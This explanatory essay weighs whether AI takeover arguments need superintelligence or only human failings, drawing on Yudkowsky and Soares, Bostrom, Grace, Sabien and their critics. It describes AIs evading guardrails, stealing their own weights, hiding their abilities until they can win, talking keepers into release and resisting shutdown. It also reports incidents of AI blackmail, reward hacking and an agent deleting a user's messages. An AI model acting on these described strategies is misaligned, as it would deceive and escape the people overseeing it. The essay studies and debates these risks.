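# Do AI risk arguments depend on superintelligence or on human weakness?

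## The two readings, and what it means for an argument to rest on one

Arguments about AI risk hold that AI could cause human extinction or leave people permanently unable to decide their own future. Critics and defenders disagree about how likely that is and what the arguments assume. On the superintelligence reading, the arguments fail unless AI becomes far more capable than humans. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* interprets the case for an international treaty on AI this way, as a claim that systems like ChatGPT and Claude are close to a sharp jump into runaway superintelligence. On the human-weakness reading, the arguments need only ordinary human fallibility and AI near human level. Some writers argue that neither superintelligence nor human weakness is needed, because enough AI systems of human ability could overpower even capable defenders.

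### One kind of story, two complaints

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. Three of its chapters tell a story about Sable, an AI system built by a fictional company called Galvanic. Sable gets around its safety guardrails and secretly copies out its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how an AI model behaves. It runs a copy of itself that nobody monitors, gains access to biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. Then it improves itself until it far surpasses every human, invents microscopic self-replicating factories, and covers the Earth with power plants and solar panels.

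In his review of the book, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) finds the story engaging but doubts it. He argues that intelligence is not the same as power, and that nothing guarantees Sable, the story's AI, would overcome one obstacle after another. Self-replicating factories might be hard to invent even for an AI that outthinks people, especially one that is only moderately superhuman. Kraus also objects to how the people in the story behave. The company behind Sable does no real safety testing, even though Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most important open problem in mathematics. Intelligence agencies detect its cyberattacks but blame human hackers. Nobody suspects an AI even though a plague goes on for years. Kraus concludes that the book has not settled the question of risk, but he does not conclude that the risk is negligible.

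*The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios*, a 2026 essay (ASI means artificial superintelligence), makes nearly the opposite complaint. It criticises other takeover stories, such as *AI 2027*, but its point also applies to Sable's. It argues that the AI in these stories has to be formidable because the writers assume that the people opposing it are at least somewhat functional. The writers assume this because they are addressing readers who doubt that AI could beat a competent civilisation. If the civilisation is in fact bad at responding to new technological threats, an AI slightly above human level in the fields that matter might be enough. A much less capable Sable would then be enough too, as long as everyone around it kept behaving as they do in the book.

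Kraus finds the carelessness hard to believe, while the essay treats it as the realistic part of the story. Whether the story needs a brilliant AI depends on which view is right, on what "needs" means, and on how capable an AI must be to count as brilliant.

### The terms

Of the terms here, superintelligence has the most settled definition. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) takes it from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book, which describes an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in virtually all domains of interest. These domains include science, planning and persuasion, so a program that excels only at chess does not qualify. Yudkowsky and Soares sometimes use a stricter definition, a machine smarter than all of humanity combined.

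Human-level AI can do roughly any intellectual task that a skilled person can do from a computer, but not far better. Holden Karnofsky uses this picture in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, where the system has no body but can do whatever a person working remotely could do. The more familiar term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), is of little use here because it can refer to either human-level AI or superintelligence. Lindsay (2025) points out in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* that its definitions range from human-level ability to a new form of life beyond human intelligence.

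A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. The word "goals" need not imply feelings. Yudkowsky and Soares would say a chess engine wants to win in the sense that it defends its queen and sets traps.

Takeover means that AI systems gain control that humans cannot take back. Karnofsky calls this "defeat", by which he means that AI systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He does not count making people less informed or subtly manipulating them.

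An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Swoboda and colleagues propose to reserve "existential risk" for extinction, because most of the AI debate is about extinction, while the philosopher Toby Ord also counts a permanent collapse of civilisation and a permanent dystopia. The threshold matters because someone can expect AI to do great damage and still deny that it could cause an existential catastrophe.

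### Three kinds of risk argument

Sable illustrates the argument about takeover by misaligned AI, which Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct in steps. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want, as King Midas discovered when he asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then tried to eat. Almost any goal gives a system reason to stay switched on, acquire resources and keep its goal from being altered. An AI that can improve its own abilities may do so repeatedly and quickly pass human level. When its developers notice that it is doing the wrong thing and try to correct it, it resists, and it wins because it is by then far better than they are at planning, persuasion and much else. The early steps concern the AI's goals, while the question of how clever it has to be concerns the end of the argument, where it must defeat the people trying to correct it.

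Misuse doesn't require an AI with aims of its own, because people supply the aims. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 demonstration in which Urbina and colleagues showed that an AI system designed to find medicines could generate thousands of candidate chemical weapons. AI could also make pathogens deadlier and give many more people expert knowledge. Neither effect requires superintelligence, but the argument does require someone malicious and defences that fail to stop them.

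The third kind, gradual loss of control, does not require any machine to revolt. The low-competence essay describes a version from the AI researcher Andrew Critch, in which competing firms automate more and more of their business. Each new system is acceptable on its own, but regulators cannot keep up with the speed and opacity of the resulting commerce. In time, the whole arrangement serves ends that have little to do with keeping people alive. Objections to Sable's scientific genius do not affect this argument or the misuse argument.

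### Premises and story assumptions

An argument rests on a premise if the conclusion fails without that premise. A story assumption is a detail that an author adds to make the argument easier to picture or believe. Without it, the author has to rewrite the story, but the argument may still stand.

Yudkowsky and Soares make this distinction themselves. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, part of the online supplement to their book, they say that they chose the setting because it is plausible and easy to write, and that their case rests on the arguments in the first part of the book. Another page, *Resources for Part II*, explains that they don't rely on the story's details because a few plausible choices in a row soon make any particular path unlikely. If a story depends on ten independent choices, each with an 80 per cent chance of being right, the whole story comes true about 11 per cent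 of the time. They reply that many different paths lead to the same ending, so the ending can be likely even though each path is unlikely.

That is a fair reply unless every path requires the same doubtful ingredient. In that case, the number of paths doesn't matter, and the ingredient is a premise whatever the author calls it.

Nanotechnology is an example. Yudkowsky's earlier essay *AGI Ruin* sketches an AI that emails DNA sequences to a commercial laboratory, receives proteins back, and gets an unwitting person to mix them into something that leads to overpowering technology. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* examines the science behind that route and finds it doubtful. It also says, rightly, that it was never meant to debunk AI risk as a whole, since that would require showing that the other routes need nanotechnology too.

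The Sable story has two main elements, the AI's power and Galvanic's carelessness. The first is a premise by Yudkowsky and Soares's own account. They complain that optimistic stories tend to make AI unrealistically powerless, and in *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?* they claim that even a massive defensive effort would probably not help much against a hostile AI smarter than humans. The second is a story assumption. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they explain that they made Galvanic fairly careful to give Sable a challenge, but not careful enough, partly because that is realistic. They could have made things far easier for Sable by having Galvanic simply tell it to improve itself as much as possible, an option they mention in *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*

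The low-competence essay takes the opposite view. It treats human incompetence as the assumption the argument needs, and the dazzling AI of the usual stories as something writers add to persuade doubtful readers. Authors can be wrong about which of their assumptions are unnecessary, but we can check by varying one while holding the other fixed.

### Four forms of human weakness

Human weakness covers several different failings, and they call for different things from the AI.

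People can be deceived into believing something false, as when an accounts clerk pays a forged invoice because it looks like all the others. People can also be persuaded, or grow attached, without any false belief about whom they are dealing with. Someone might lend money to a charming friend for the fifth time, knowing that the first four loans were never repaid. Similarly, a user might take a companion chatbot's side while knowing that it is a program.

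Other people cooperate without being convinced, because someone has bribed or threatened them. A guard might leave a door unlocked for cash, or because a stranger has threatened his children. Karnofsky expects that AI systems could recruit human allies in all of these ways, and also by sincerely promising them better treatment once the AIs are in charge.

The last form is carelessness and failure to coordinate. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, was trying out an AI assistant called OpenClaw when it suddenly began deleting her messages in bulk. According to the low-competence essay, she had to run to her computer to stop it. Coordination can fail even when each person is being fairly sensible, as when two firms both skip a month of testing because each expects the other to release first.

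Deception, persuasion, bribery and threats depend partly on how good the AI is at influencing people, while human carelessness requires nothing of the AI. An AI that needs one accomplice can look for one among billions of people, so a society should count as competent if its safeguards hold even when someone in it takes a bribe.

The human-weakness reading needs a standard for what counts as a competent response. Swoboda and colleagues warn that if every decision that ends badly counts as frailty, then frailty lies behind every harm technology has ever done, and saying so tells us nothing. Kraus's suggestions make a reasonable standard. Researchers would stop and investigate when an AI starts to reason in a language they cannot read. Companies would protect the weights, and laboratories would tighten their security. Cheap AI models would search the memories and messages of more capable ones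 for signs of malice. People respond competently if they do most of this in time, and poorly if they mostly do not.

### The four cases

Combining two levels of AI ability with two levels of quality in the human response gives four cases. Ability means how well a single system performs the tasks a scenario requires, so a million copies of a human-level AI still count as human-level, even if their number is alarming.

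| | People respond competently | People respond poorly |
|---|---|---|
| AI far above human level | If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: catastrophe. Kraus: unsettled. | If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: catastrophe, as in the story of Sable. |
| AI near human level | Cold Takes: AIs could win if they were numerous and acted together. | *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios*: catastrophe is possible. Newport: serious harm, but no catastrophe. |

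Cal Newport, a computer scientist, is the sceptic in the bottom right corner. He wrote *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* after the summer of 2026, when AI agents in an OpenAI hacking test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He thinks OpenAI was reckless, and he expects similar recklessness from companies that believe they are racing towards superintelligence. But he predicts "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk".

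The bottom row determines which reading is correct. If neither case there can end in existential catastrophe, the arguments need superintelligence. If catastrophe can follow only when people respond poorly, the human-weakness reading is correct, and superintelligence was just a story assumption. If it can follow even when people respond competently, the arguments need neither superintelligence nor human weakness. The top row addresses the separate question of whether a competent response would save anyone from an AI far above human level.

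Whether a case will arise is a separate question from how it would end. Newport says that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine. If he is right, the cases in the top row won't arise, but how they would end remains open. Kraus similarly doubts that society will sleepwalk for as long as Sable's story requires.

A person can accept both kinds of argument. The low-competence essay argues that moderately capable AI could defeat a careless civilisation, and also that superintelligence is a real threat which will kill whoever is left. These are separate arguments with different premises.

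## The case that superintelligence would defeat even competent humans

Galvanic's carelessness makes Sable's task easy, but the people who worry most about superintelligence don't think a careful company would do much better. They argue that once an AI is far enough ahead of us, good security and alert staff only delay the loss. Nick Bostrom worked out how this could happen in *Superintelligence* (2014). Yudkowsky, Soares and other writers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) make the same case more bluntly.

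### Bostrom's six superpowers

Bostrom picks the six abilities he thinks would matter most to an AI trying to take control of the world, and calls them cognitive superpowers. An AI has one of these superpowers only if its ability in that area substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation, so an AI slightly better at hacking than the best hacker alive would not qualify.

Intelligence amplification is skill at AI research, which a system can use to make itself smarter. It is special because a system that has it can build any of the other five skills on the list that it lacks. For example, an AI with poor social skills could redesign itself to improve them.

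Strategizing is the ability to plan for distant goals and overcome intelligent opposition. An AI with this superpower might predict that a rebellion would fail now but succeed in three years, and so behave helpfully until then.

Social manipulation means modelling and persuading people. The AI could recruit supporters, steer governments, or talk its keepers into releasing it from a sealed computer. Yudkowsky has acted out this kind of escape with volunteers in his AI-box experiments. Hacking could also free the AI, and would let it steal money and processing power and seize infrastructure or military robots.

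With technology research, the AI could design new weapons and surveillance systems, which would give it force of its own. Economic productivity is the least sinister of the six. The AI would do intellectual work that people willingly pay for and spend the proceeds on hardware, services and influence.

Careful people would defend against some of these better than others. Social manipulation exploits gullibility, and hacking exploits programmers' mistakes. But nobody has to be foolish for an AI to invent a better weapon or run a more profitable business. Human weakness would help Bostrom's AI succeed sooner, but his argument doesn't depend on it.

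### From superpowers to world domination

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as technological and other advantages great enough for a project to achieve complete world domination.

Whether anyone gets that far ahead depends largely on the speed of what he calls takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Rivals in a technological race are often a few months or a few years apart. If takeoff lasts days, the leader will probably finish it before the runner-up starts, and will for a while have the world's only superintelligence. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time. A takeoff of months or years could produce either outcome.

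A lead isn't always enough. The United States had the atomic bomb four years before the Soviet Union and did not conquer the world with it. Bostrom argues that human governments hold back for reasons an AI might not share. Their leaders may be content with less than everything, or unsure that the gamble would succeed, and they have to persuade colleagues, soldiers and voters to go along. An AI whose copies all pursue the same goal would have less trouble getting them to cooperate.

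In Bostrom's takeover scenario, researchers first build an AI that can help to improve itself but still depends on them. It eventually becomes better at AI design than they are and improves itself until it has all six superpowers. It then prepares in secret by hiding how capable it has become, behaving well, escaping any confinement and gathering resources. Once nobody can stop it, it drops the pretence. It might kill people at the outset to remove opposition, or just keep building until they have nowhere left to live. Soares said much the same on the Clearer Thinking podcast, arguing that if AIs don't care about us and use the world's resources for their own ends, we tend to die as a side effect.

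Sable, by contrast, attacks before it is vastly superhuman, so the scenario requires less capability from the AI at the start and more blunders from the people around it.

Competent people would try to stop the AI while it was still preparing. In *Can we just pull the plug?*, another page of their online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a smarter-than-human AI would conceal its plans until it was too late to respond. By the time the operators noticed an escape, the AI could be running in a rogue state's datacentre, or as smaller copies on stolen computers. They also say that companies hate to shut down a source of revenue, and that companies have already found reasons to dismiss each incident in which they saw an AI planning to steal its own weights.

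The argument about revenue depends on human weakness, so it wouldn't apply to a competent company. The supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies also relies on human weakness when it gives "They won't" rather than "They can't" as its short answer to whether developers can keep an AI in a box. Against competent humans, the AI has to rely on concealment, which must work from the day it first has something to hide.

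### The chess argument

Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody should expect to know exactly how a superintelligence would defeat humans. In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, they say they could not predict the moves of the chess program Stockfish 17, because they would have to be at least as good at chess as it is, but they could easily predict that it would beat them. They argue that the smarter an AI is, the harder it is to predict what it will do and the easier it is to predict that it will achieve its goals.

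The chess argument is right about chess, and it shows that being unable to think of a way for a superintelligence to beat us is only weak evidence that there isn't one. But to conclude that a superintelligence would defeat us, we also need the world to resemble chess in several respects.

We are confident that Stockfish would win because it has repeatedly beaten strong players, but no superintelligence has such a record. The conclusion that one would win follows mostly from the definition of superintelligence, which presumably includes superior ability in war, politics and business. Bostrom's superpowers come even closer to guaranteeing victory by definition, since each is an advantage over the rest of the world combined. This makes the conclusion fairly safe, but leaves open whether an AI would ever get that far ahead and whether people could stop it before it did.

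Both sides in chess also start with the same pieces. A good human player can beat Stockfish if Stockfish starts without its queen. Humans would start with the armies, the power stations and the chips that the AI runs on, while the AI would start with little besides its intelligence. Intelligence could make up for that disadvantage only if it greatly improved performance, and AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues from chaos theory that some tasks have a low ceiling on performance, even for an arbitrarily intelligent agent.

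Humans might also have an advantage in numbers. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* recalls AlphaZero, a program that trained for less than 24 hours in 2017 and then decisively beat the Stockfish chess engine of the time. Its author would bet their life savings on AlphaZero against all the world's grandmasters working together, with a day for each move. That is probably a good bet, but the grandmasters have to agree on each move, so the hundredth adds very little. In a real conflict, a hundred people can do a hundred different things, so it is much less clear that an AI cleverer than each of them would be stronger than all of them together.

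AlphaZero could also learn everything it needed by playing against itself, whereas an AI developing a new weapon has to find out how real materials and cells behave. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that minds thinking a thousand times faster than humanity would not necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster. They compare this to a three-hour shopping trip, with two hours spent riding a horse to the shop and back and one hour in the shop. A car ten times faster cuts the travel to twelve minutes, but the hour in the shop remains, so the trip is only two and a half times faster. They add that a smarter mind would learn more from each experiment and run more of them at once. Even so, a competent defender might notice something during the time the experiments take.

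A stronger player can also fail in positions that weaker players solve, or lose to opponents that weaker players beat. In the discussion under *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)*, players point to positions that people can solve and chess programs can't, though the programs still dominate overall. In *I Am Going To Hit AI With A Hammer*, the blogger kingcnut describes AtakGo, a program so bad at Go that children can beat it. Yet it always beats KataGo, which is far better than any human, using a strategy that relies on KataGo passing its turn while far ahead.

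Yudkowsky and Soares dismiss such hopes in *Won't we be able to exploit the AI's critical weakness?*, calling it "Hollywood logic" to imagine that a superintelligence must lack creativity or fail to understand love. KataGo's flaw was real and more mundane, but KataGo can't detect that it is losing to a trick and change its approach, as a general intellect presumably could. People would also have to find a trick that worked on a superintelligence before the one conflict that mattered.

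### Takeover without hostility

People might give away their starting advantage. In *Takeover Not Required* (2025), Duncan Sabien argues that a superintelligence would not need to seize the power grid, the financial system or the internet, because people would already have put it in charge of these systems. MIRI published the essay as Sabien's own view rather than the institute's.

He starts with the power people already give to useful AI. In 2016 Google used DeepMind's AI to cut the energy used to cool its servers by 40 per cent. Safety researchers used to argue about how strictly developers would isolate advanced systems, but developers now routinely let their models write and run code, and engineers rush to connect them to every tool they can. People give the most power to the best AI they can find. A system able to threaten all of humanity would be the most capable one available, so it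 would probably already be running much of the economy.

Sabien illustrates the pressure with two investment firms that have equally good trading AIs. One employs a team to understand each recommendation before acting on it, while the other follows every recommendation without checking it. If the AIs reliably outperform human traders, the second firm can make hundreds or thousands more trades a day and will earn far more.

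The AI gets harder to remove once people depend on it. Suppose a hospital saves a hundred lives a week, and then two hundred with AI. People would then see removing the AI as letting a hundred patients die each week, rather than as a return to normal. A wider shutdown would also need agreement. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting all electric power for two minutes in his honour. Critics said this would cost tens of millions of dollars and put lives at risk, and President Hoover settled for asking people to dim their lights for one minute.

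Sabien assumes fairly ordinary people, who buy what works, keep up with their rivals and disagree about dangers they haven't seen. None of them has to be stupid, and the hospital is surely right to value its patients. He also assumes that developers release their best systems promptly, and that cautious organizations lose ground to competitors faster than regulators or customers reward them. The trading example depends on the AI being reliable, because a firm that blindly obeyed a worse one might fail within a year.

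These are assumptions about a failure to coordinate, so Sabien shows how people as they are might give the AI the advantage it lacks, not that competent humans would lose. He accepts that stopping is physically possible and says that MIRI's main focus is to convince humanity to do it, but he doesn't expect it to happen without institutions that do not yet exist. On his view, human competence could still save us, provided we used it before anyone built a superintelligence.

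### Parables and evidence

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, criticise Yudkowsky and Soares for offering parables instead of evidence. They write for Mechanize, a company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the argument. In the main chapter on misalignment in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, they count roughly 800 words of dialogue between two aliens, over 1,400 words about a fictional AI called Mink, and effectively no research on AIs trained with current methods. The book's online supplement does list real incidents, though, such as blackmail by Claude Opus 4 and Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues answer that such behaviour is rare, and human rather than alien.

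The two sides disagree mostly about what AIs would want, and less than it seems about what a powerful enough AI could do. Barnett and colleagues accept that people genetically engineered for intelligence over many generations could eventually defeat everyone else easily. But they reject the sharp line that Yudkowsky and Soares draw between "before", when an AI is too weak to kill us all, and "after", when any attempt would succeed. If there is such a line, whatever keeps the AI safe has to work on the first try. Adler, in his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contrasts this with spaceflight, where a failed landing sets engineers back a few years and hundreds of millions of dollars, but they can try again.

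Barnett and colleagues think there is a wide middle ground between being easy to shut down and being able to take over the world easily. Microsoft, for example, would be hard to shut down but can't easily take over the world. They argue that AIs will pass through a similar stage, during which we will be able to spot problems and correct them. They say OpenAI made its models dramatically more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them and patching what went wrong.

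However, a lack of rebellions in the middle stage may be misleading. S.K. argues in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* that the best AIs probably know when people are testing them, and that an AI may not bother to rebel unless it knows that it can escape or take over. If so, an AI waiting for its chance would pass the same tests as a loyal one. That is a serious problem, but every AI in the middle stage would have to judge its chances well for there to be no failed rebellions. Some would presumably overrate themselves and get caught, as human plotters do, and competent people would learn from it.

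The same reasoning makes the theory hard to falsify. If a hostile AI would behave well until it could win, good behaviour today is only weak evidence against hostility. Suppose a friendly AI would pass a test 99 per cent of the time and a patient hostile one 98 per cent. A pass then hardly changes the odds, and our conclusion depends almost entirely on what we believed beforehand. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office. The cookies could be part of a plot to poison everyone, but nobody should think so without specific evidence.

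Sabien replies in a forum comment that MIRI did make predictions about AI at today's level, and that they are coming true. Sabien's examples include deception, hacking and brittle proxies, which are stand-ins for the intended goal that stop matching it when conditions change. A commenter under the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay denies that MIRI deserves credit for these predictions. Researchers already knew that AIs exploit badly chosen rewards. In a 1998 paper, a simulated cyclist rode in circles because it earned rewards for riding towards its goal and received no penalty for riding away.

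Bostrom's book has also been called unfalsifiable. One reply to *The unfalsifiable belief in doomsday superintelligence* concedes that the book would have been more impressive if it had made bold short-term predictions that came true. The reply also grants that the book was "weakly unfalsifiable", but says the same of almost every book.

The objection is a better reason to question Yudkowsky and Soares's confidence than their logic. An argument about future AIs can be valid without a demonstration in present ones, but its conclusion is only as certain as its premises, and the premise that current training methods will produce deadly goals needs evidence. Their claim that a hostile superintelligence would beat us holds up better, partly because these critics largely accept it.

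### If superintelligence is impossible or distant

That argument gives reason for alarm only if someone can build a superintelligence, which may never be possible. Sabien says that today's systems are nowhere near superintelligence and are not powerful enough to threaten humanity.

A long wait for superintelligence would have nearly the same effect. *Superintelligence FAQ* describes a slow path on which AI reaches average human intelligence in 2070, Einstein's in 2120 and an IQ of 340 in 2190. People would have noticed the trend by 2050. For fifty years after 2070, some people would still be smarter than the AIs and would have time to test and retest the AIs' programming. The FAQ concedes that planning now would have little point on that path, because people in 2070 will have so many more resources. Sabien wants people to start the groundwork at once, but he is writing about powerful AIs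 in the near future. Someone who expected superintelligence to take two centuries could accept everything Bostrom says about superpowers and still reasonably spend the next few decades on something else.

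## The case that the scenarios assume unrealistic powers

Barnett and colleagues dispute claims about what a powerful AI would want, but they largely accept that it could defeat us. Other critics doubt that even a vast advantage in intelligence would give an AI the power these scenarios need. That is a separate question from whether anyone will build such an AI. Someone could expect superintelligence by 2030 and still doubt that it could seize power.

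Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, collect many versions of the claim that superintelligence is too distant to matter yet, including a comparison with worrying about overpopulation on Mars. They reply that learning to make AI safe may take longer than building it. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, questions the speed of progress. AIs may help build better AIs, but technology has long helped people build better technology, and such a feedback loop can be slow. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), add that if an AI's ability depends mainly on data and computing power, it can't keep improving just by rewriting its own code. If these arguments are right, we may have more time, but they don't show that a superintelligence would be weak once it existed.

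### Where human power comes from

Grace thinks people who worry about AI often misunderstand where human power comes from. They point out that humans dominate other animals because we are more intelligent, and infer that something more intelligent would dominate us. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob is less intelligent than Alice, but he inherits what she and millions of later people discovered, and he has banks, instant messaging and an economy to trade with.

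Without any of this, a machine as clever as a person would achieve about as much as Alice. Even with it, an AI twice as smart as any human wouldn't get technology twice as good, because each person adds almost nothing to the total stock of technology, and doubling that contribution would still add almost nothing. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the famously brilliant John von Neumann among them. Grace says that if we expect an AI somewhat smarter than a person to invent better weapons by itself, we are confusing a person with a society and are wrong by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

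One reply is that AIs could form a society too, and Grace accepts much of this. She guesses that AIs would be better than people at coordinating and at learning from humanity's stock of knowledge, so they might be even better placed than the usual argument suggests. She also thinks the total amount of thinking matters. In her view, AIs that were together slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, but AIs as capable as a million modern civilisations probably could. Her argument is therefore strong against scenarios with a lone genius, like Sable on the day it escapes, but much weaker against scenarios with a large population of AIs that share what they learn.

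It also has exceptions in fields that depend on a few very talented people. If the best mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty nine but no individual can solve a ten, then all of humanity working together can't solve a ten either. An AI slightly better than the best mathematician would then be better than everyone combined.

Another reason Grace doubts that intelligence is enough is that power also depends on money, allies and legal rights. People with an IQ of 130 apparently earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not very powerful. This is weak evidence about a mind far outside the human range, especially one that can copy itself, but it does suggest that a merely clever AI would need people to give it opportunities.

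Grace imagines a world in which AIs own nothing, can't vote and earn no wages, because their owners keep the proceeds of their work. The AIs are also very persuasive, so people are always at risk of handing them power. The main safeguard is the widespread understanding that the AIs are psychopaths. This assumes a lot about people. Sabien's investment firms give their AIs more freedom because it is profitable, which is a reason to doubt the assumption.

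### People with tools

Takeover stories usually match future AI against people as they are now. Grace objects that future people will have better tools. An AI that made art by itself would have been much faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist in late 2022, who could use an image generator. If people keep getting tools as capable as the most advanced AIs, those AIs may never get far ahead. Barak and Edelman similarly imagine a contest between two firms, one run entirely by AI and the other by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers.

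A good reply comes from chess. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of humans and chess programs consistently beat programs playing alone. Barak and Edelman acknowledge that there seem to have been no major tournaments for such teams since AlphaZero, presumably because the human would no longer contribute anything. The human chief executive might eventually have nothing to contribute either.

Grace also lists advantages an independent AI would keep. People might have no tool with the same ability, or the tool might be awkward to use. Someone who can multiply large numbers in their head may buy cheaper groceries than someone who can't, but for a large financial decision anyone can get out a calculator. She therefore expects people with tools to keep up with AI on large, slow tasks such as advanced science, and to do worse when a situation changes quickly. A conflict with an AI could involve many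 quick decisions.

### Headroom

Headroom is how far performance at a task can rise above the best human level. Tic-tac-toe has none, since a superintelligence playing within the rules can't win more often than a competent adult. Forks have very little. Grace suggests they are already 95 per cent as good as they can be, so an AI might improve them faster than human designers without ever making one twice as good. Difficult tasks can lack headroom too. The weather is chaotic, so AI probably can't forecast it much further ahead than people can.

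Other tasks have plenty of headroom above human performance. Calculators could beat us at arithmetic by a huge margin because people can hold only a few digits in their heads. An AI could also do far better than people at tasks limited by thinking time. Grace guesses that there is a lot of headroom in the areas that matter, though she doesn't consider this obvious.

Her most important concession is that in competitive tasks, such as war, politics and hacking, being better than an opponent stays valuable for as long as the opponent keeps competing. Improving a fork, by contrast, eventually stops being useful. A general may win by predicting a battle only slightly better than the enemy does. So a limit on how well anyone can do a task protects people only if they are already close to it.

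Grace describes how competition might leave everything much as it was, with excellent AI prosecutors facing excellent AI defence lawyers. This depends on both sides having equally good AI. If the defendant has only a human lawyer, I'd expect the prosecution to win.

### Planning years ahead

Barak and Edelman accept that AI will surpass people in many fields, including hacking and software engineering. They also assume, for the sake of argument, that someone will build an AI with long-term goals. They deny that this AI would have an insurmountable advantage over people using AIs with short-term goals.

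A short-term goal, as they use the term, is to produce something that others can judge on its own merits, such as a piece of software or a bridge design. Setting a company's strategy for the next decade is a long-term goal, because nobody can judge the strategy with confidence until the company has tried it. Taking over the world is also a long-term goal, and might require setting up companies, winning political campaigns in several countries and building secret laboratories.

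Better thinking helps less as plans get longer. A sophisticated weather model easily beats a crude one over a few days, but its advantage shrinks in longer forecasts until both are no better than a simple rule of thumb. Barak and Edelman expect the same in business and politics because both involve many people reacting to one another. A chess program can sacrifice its queen because it can work out the possible replies, whereas an elaborate plan in the real world may fail because a minister resigns or a factory floods.

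Barak and Edelman cite test scores from the Swedish army as evidence that leadership depends on more than raw cognitive skill. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the average, while chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 above it, despite earning three times as much. If raw cognitive skill were the key to leadership, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1 per cent. This is weak evidence about AI, because firms may choose leaders for their confidence or connections, and none of the people tested was anywhere near superintelligent.

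Another argument is that long-term planning is hard to train. Suppose an AI gets a reward only at the end of a task, and each step has a 1 per cent chance of leading to a dead end. It will finish a 100-step task about 37 per cent of the time but a 500-step task less than 1 per cent of the time, so on the longer task it will rarely get the feedback it needs. AI systems have become much better at long tasks since 2022, so this argument is less persuasive than it was.

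A commenter under the essay objects that an AI has to find only one long-term strategy that people can't match, so Barak and Edelman would have to rule out every such strategy. Another points out that scientists also make long-term plans, while many chief executives are thinking about the next quarter. Richard Hamilton, for example, outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, long before anyone knew whether it would work, and Grigori Perelman eventually turned it into a proof.

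A better reply is that takeover may not require an elaborate plan. An AI could gather money and computing power, avoid suspicion and wait for an opportunity without knowing in advance what it would be. Unpredictability would make any particular plan less likely to work, but it would do less to stop an AI that could change plans faster than people could respond.

### Difficult people

Barak and Edelman are sceptical of social manipulation, one of Bostrom's six superpowers. They say that anyone who has tried to persuade a dog to give up a bone knows how little an advantage in intelligence can achieve. Adam Elkus extends this point in *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023), arguing that an AI without a body would depend on people to act for it, and that people are unreliable.

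Elkus's main example is Vladimir Putin's invasion of Ukraine. Putin planned it largely alone and relied on informants, spies and officers who told him what he wanted to hear. He expected collaborators and weak resistance, and was wrong about both. Elkus also recalls that public health organisations, despite their experts and data, failed to get many Americans to wear masks during the Covid-19 pandemic. An AI planning world domination would presumably need people to do more than wear masks. People might also cheat it, as Uber and Lyft drivers did when they colluded to make the companies' software raise fares.

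An AI could avoid some of Putin's difficulties by using copies of itself as informants, since they would have no reason to flatter it. Unlike the mask campaign, it also wouldn't need to persuade most people. And a public too unruly for an AI to manage may also be too unruly for a government to organise against one. Elkus accepts that his objections don't decisively refute the scenarios. But he is right that human irrationality usually helps the AI in them and seldom gets in its way.

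### AI as a normal technology

The arguments so far concern what an AI could do with its intelligence, while Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, concentrate on what people would let it do. They use "normal" to mean that we shouldn't treat AI as a separate species that is likely to become superintelligent and act on its own. They don't mean that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

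According to *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor's main disagreement with people who fear superintelligence is over whether more capable AI automatically becomes more powerful. If it did, safety would depend on controlling its goals. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that it does, so they look for safety in institutions, incentives and regulation. For example, a bank might use a brilliant trading AI and still limit how much money the AI can move.

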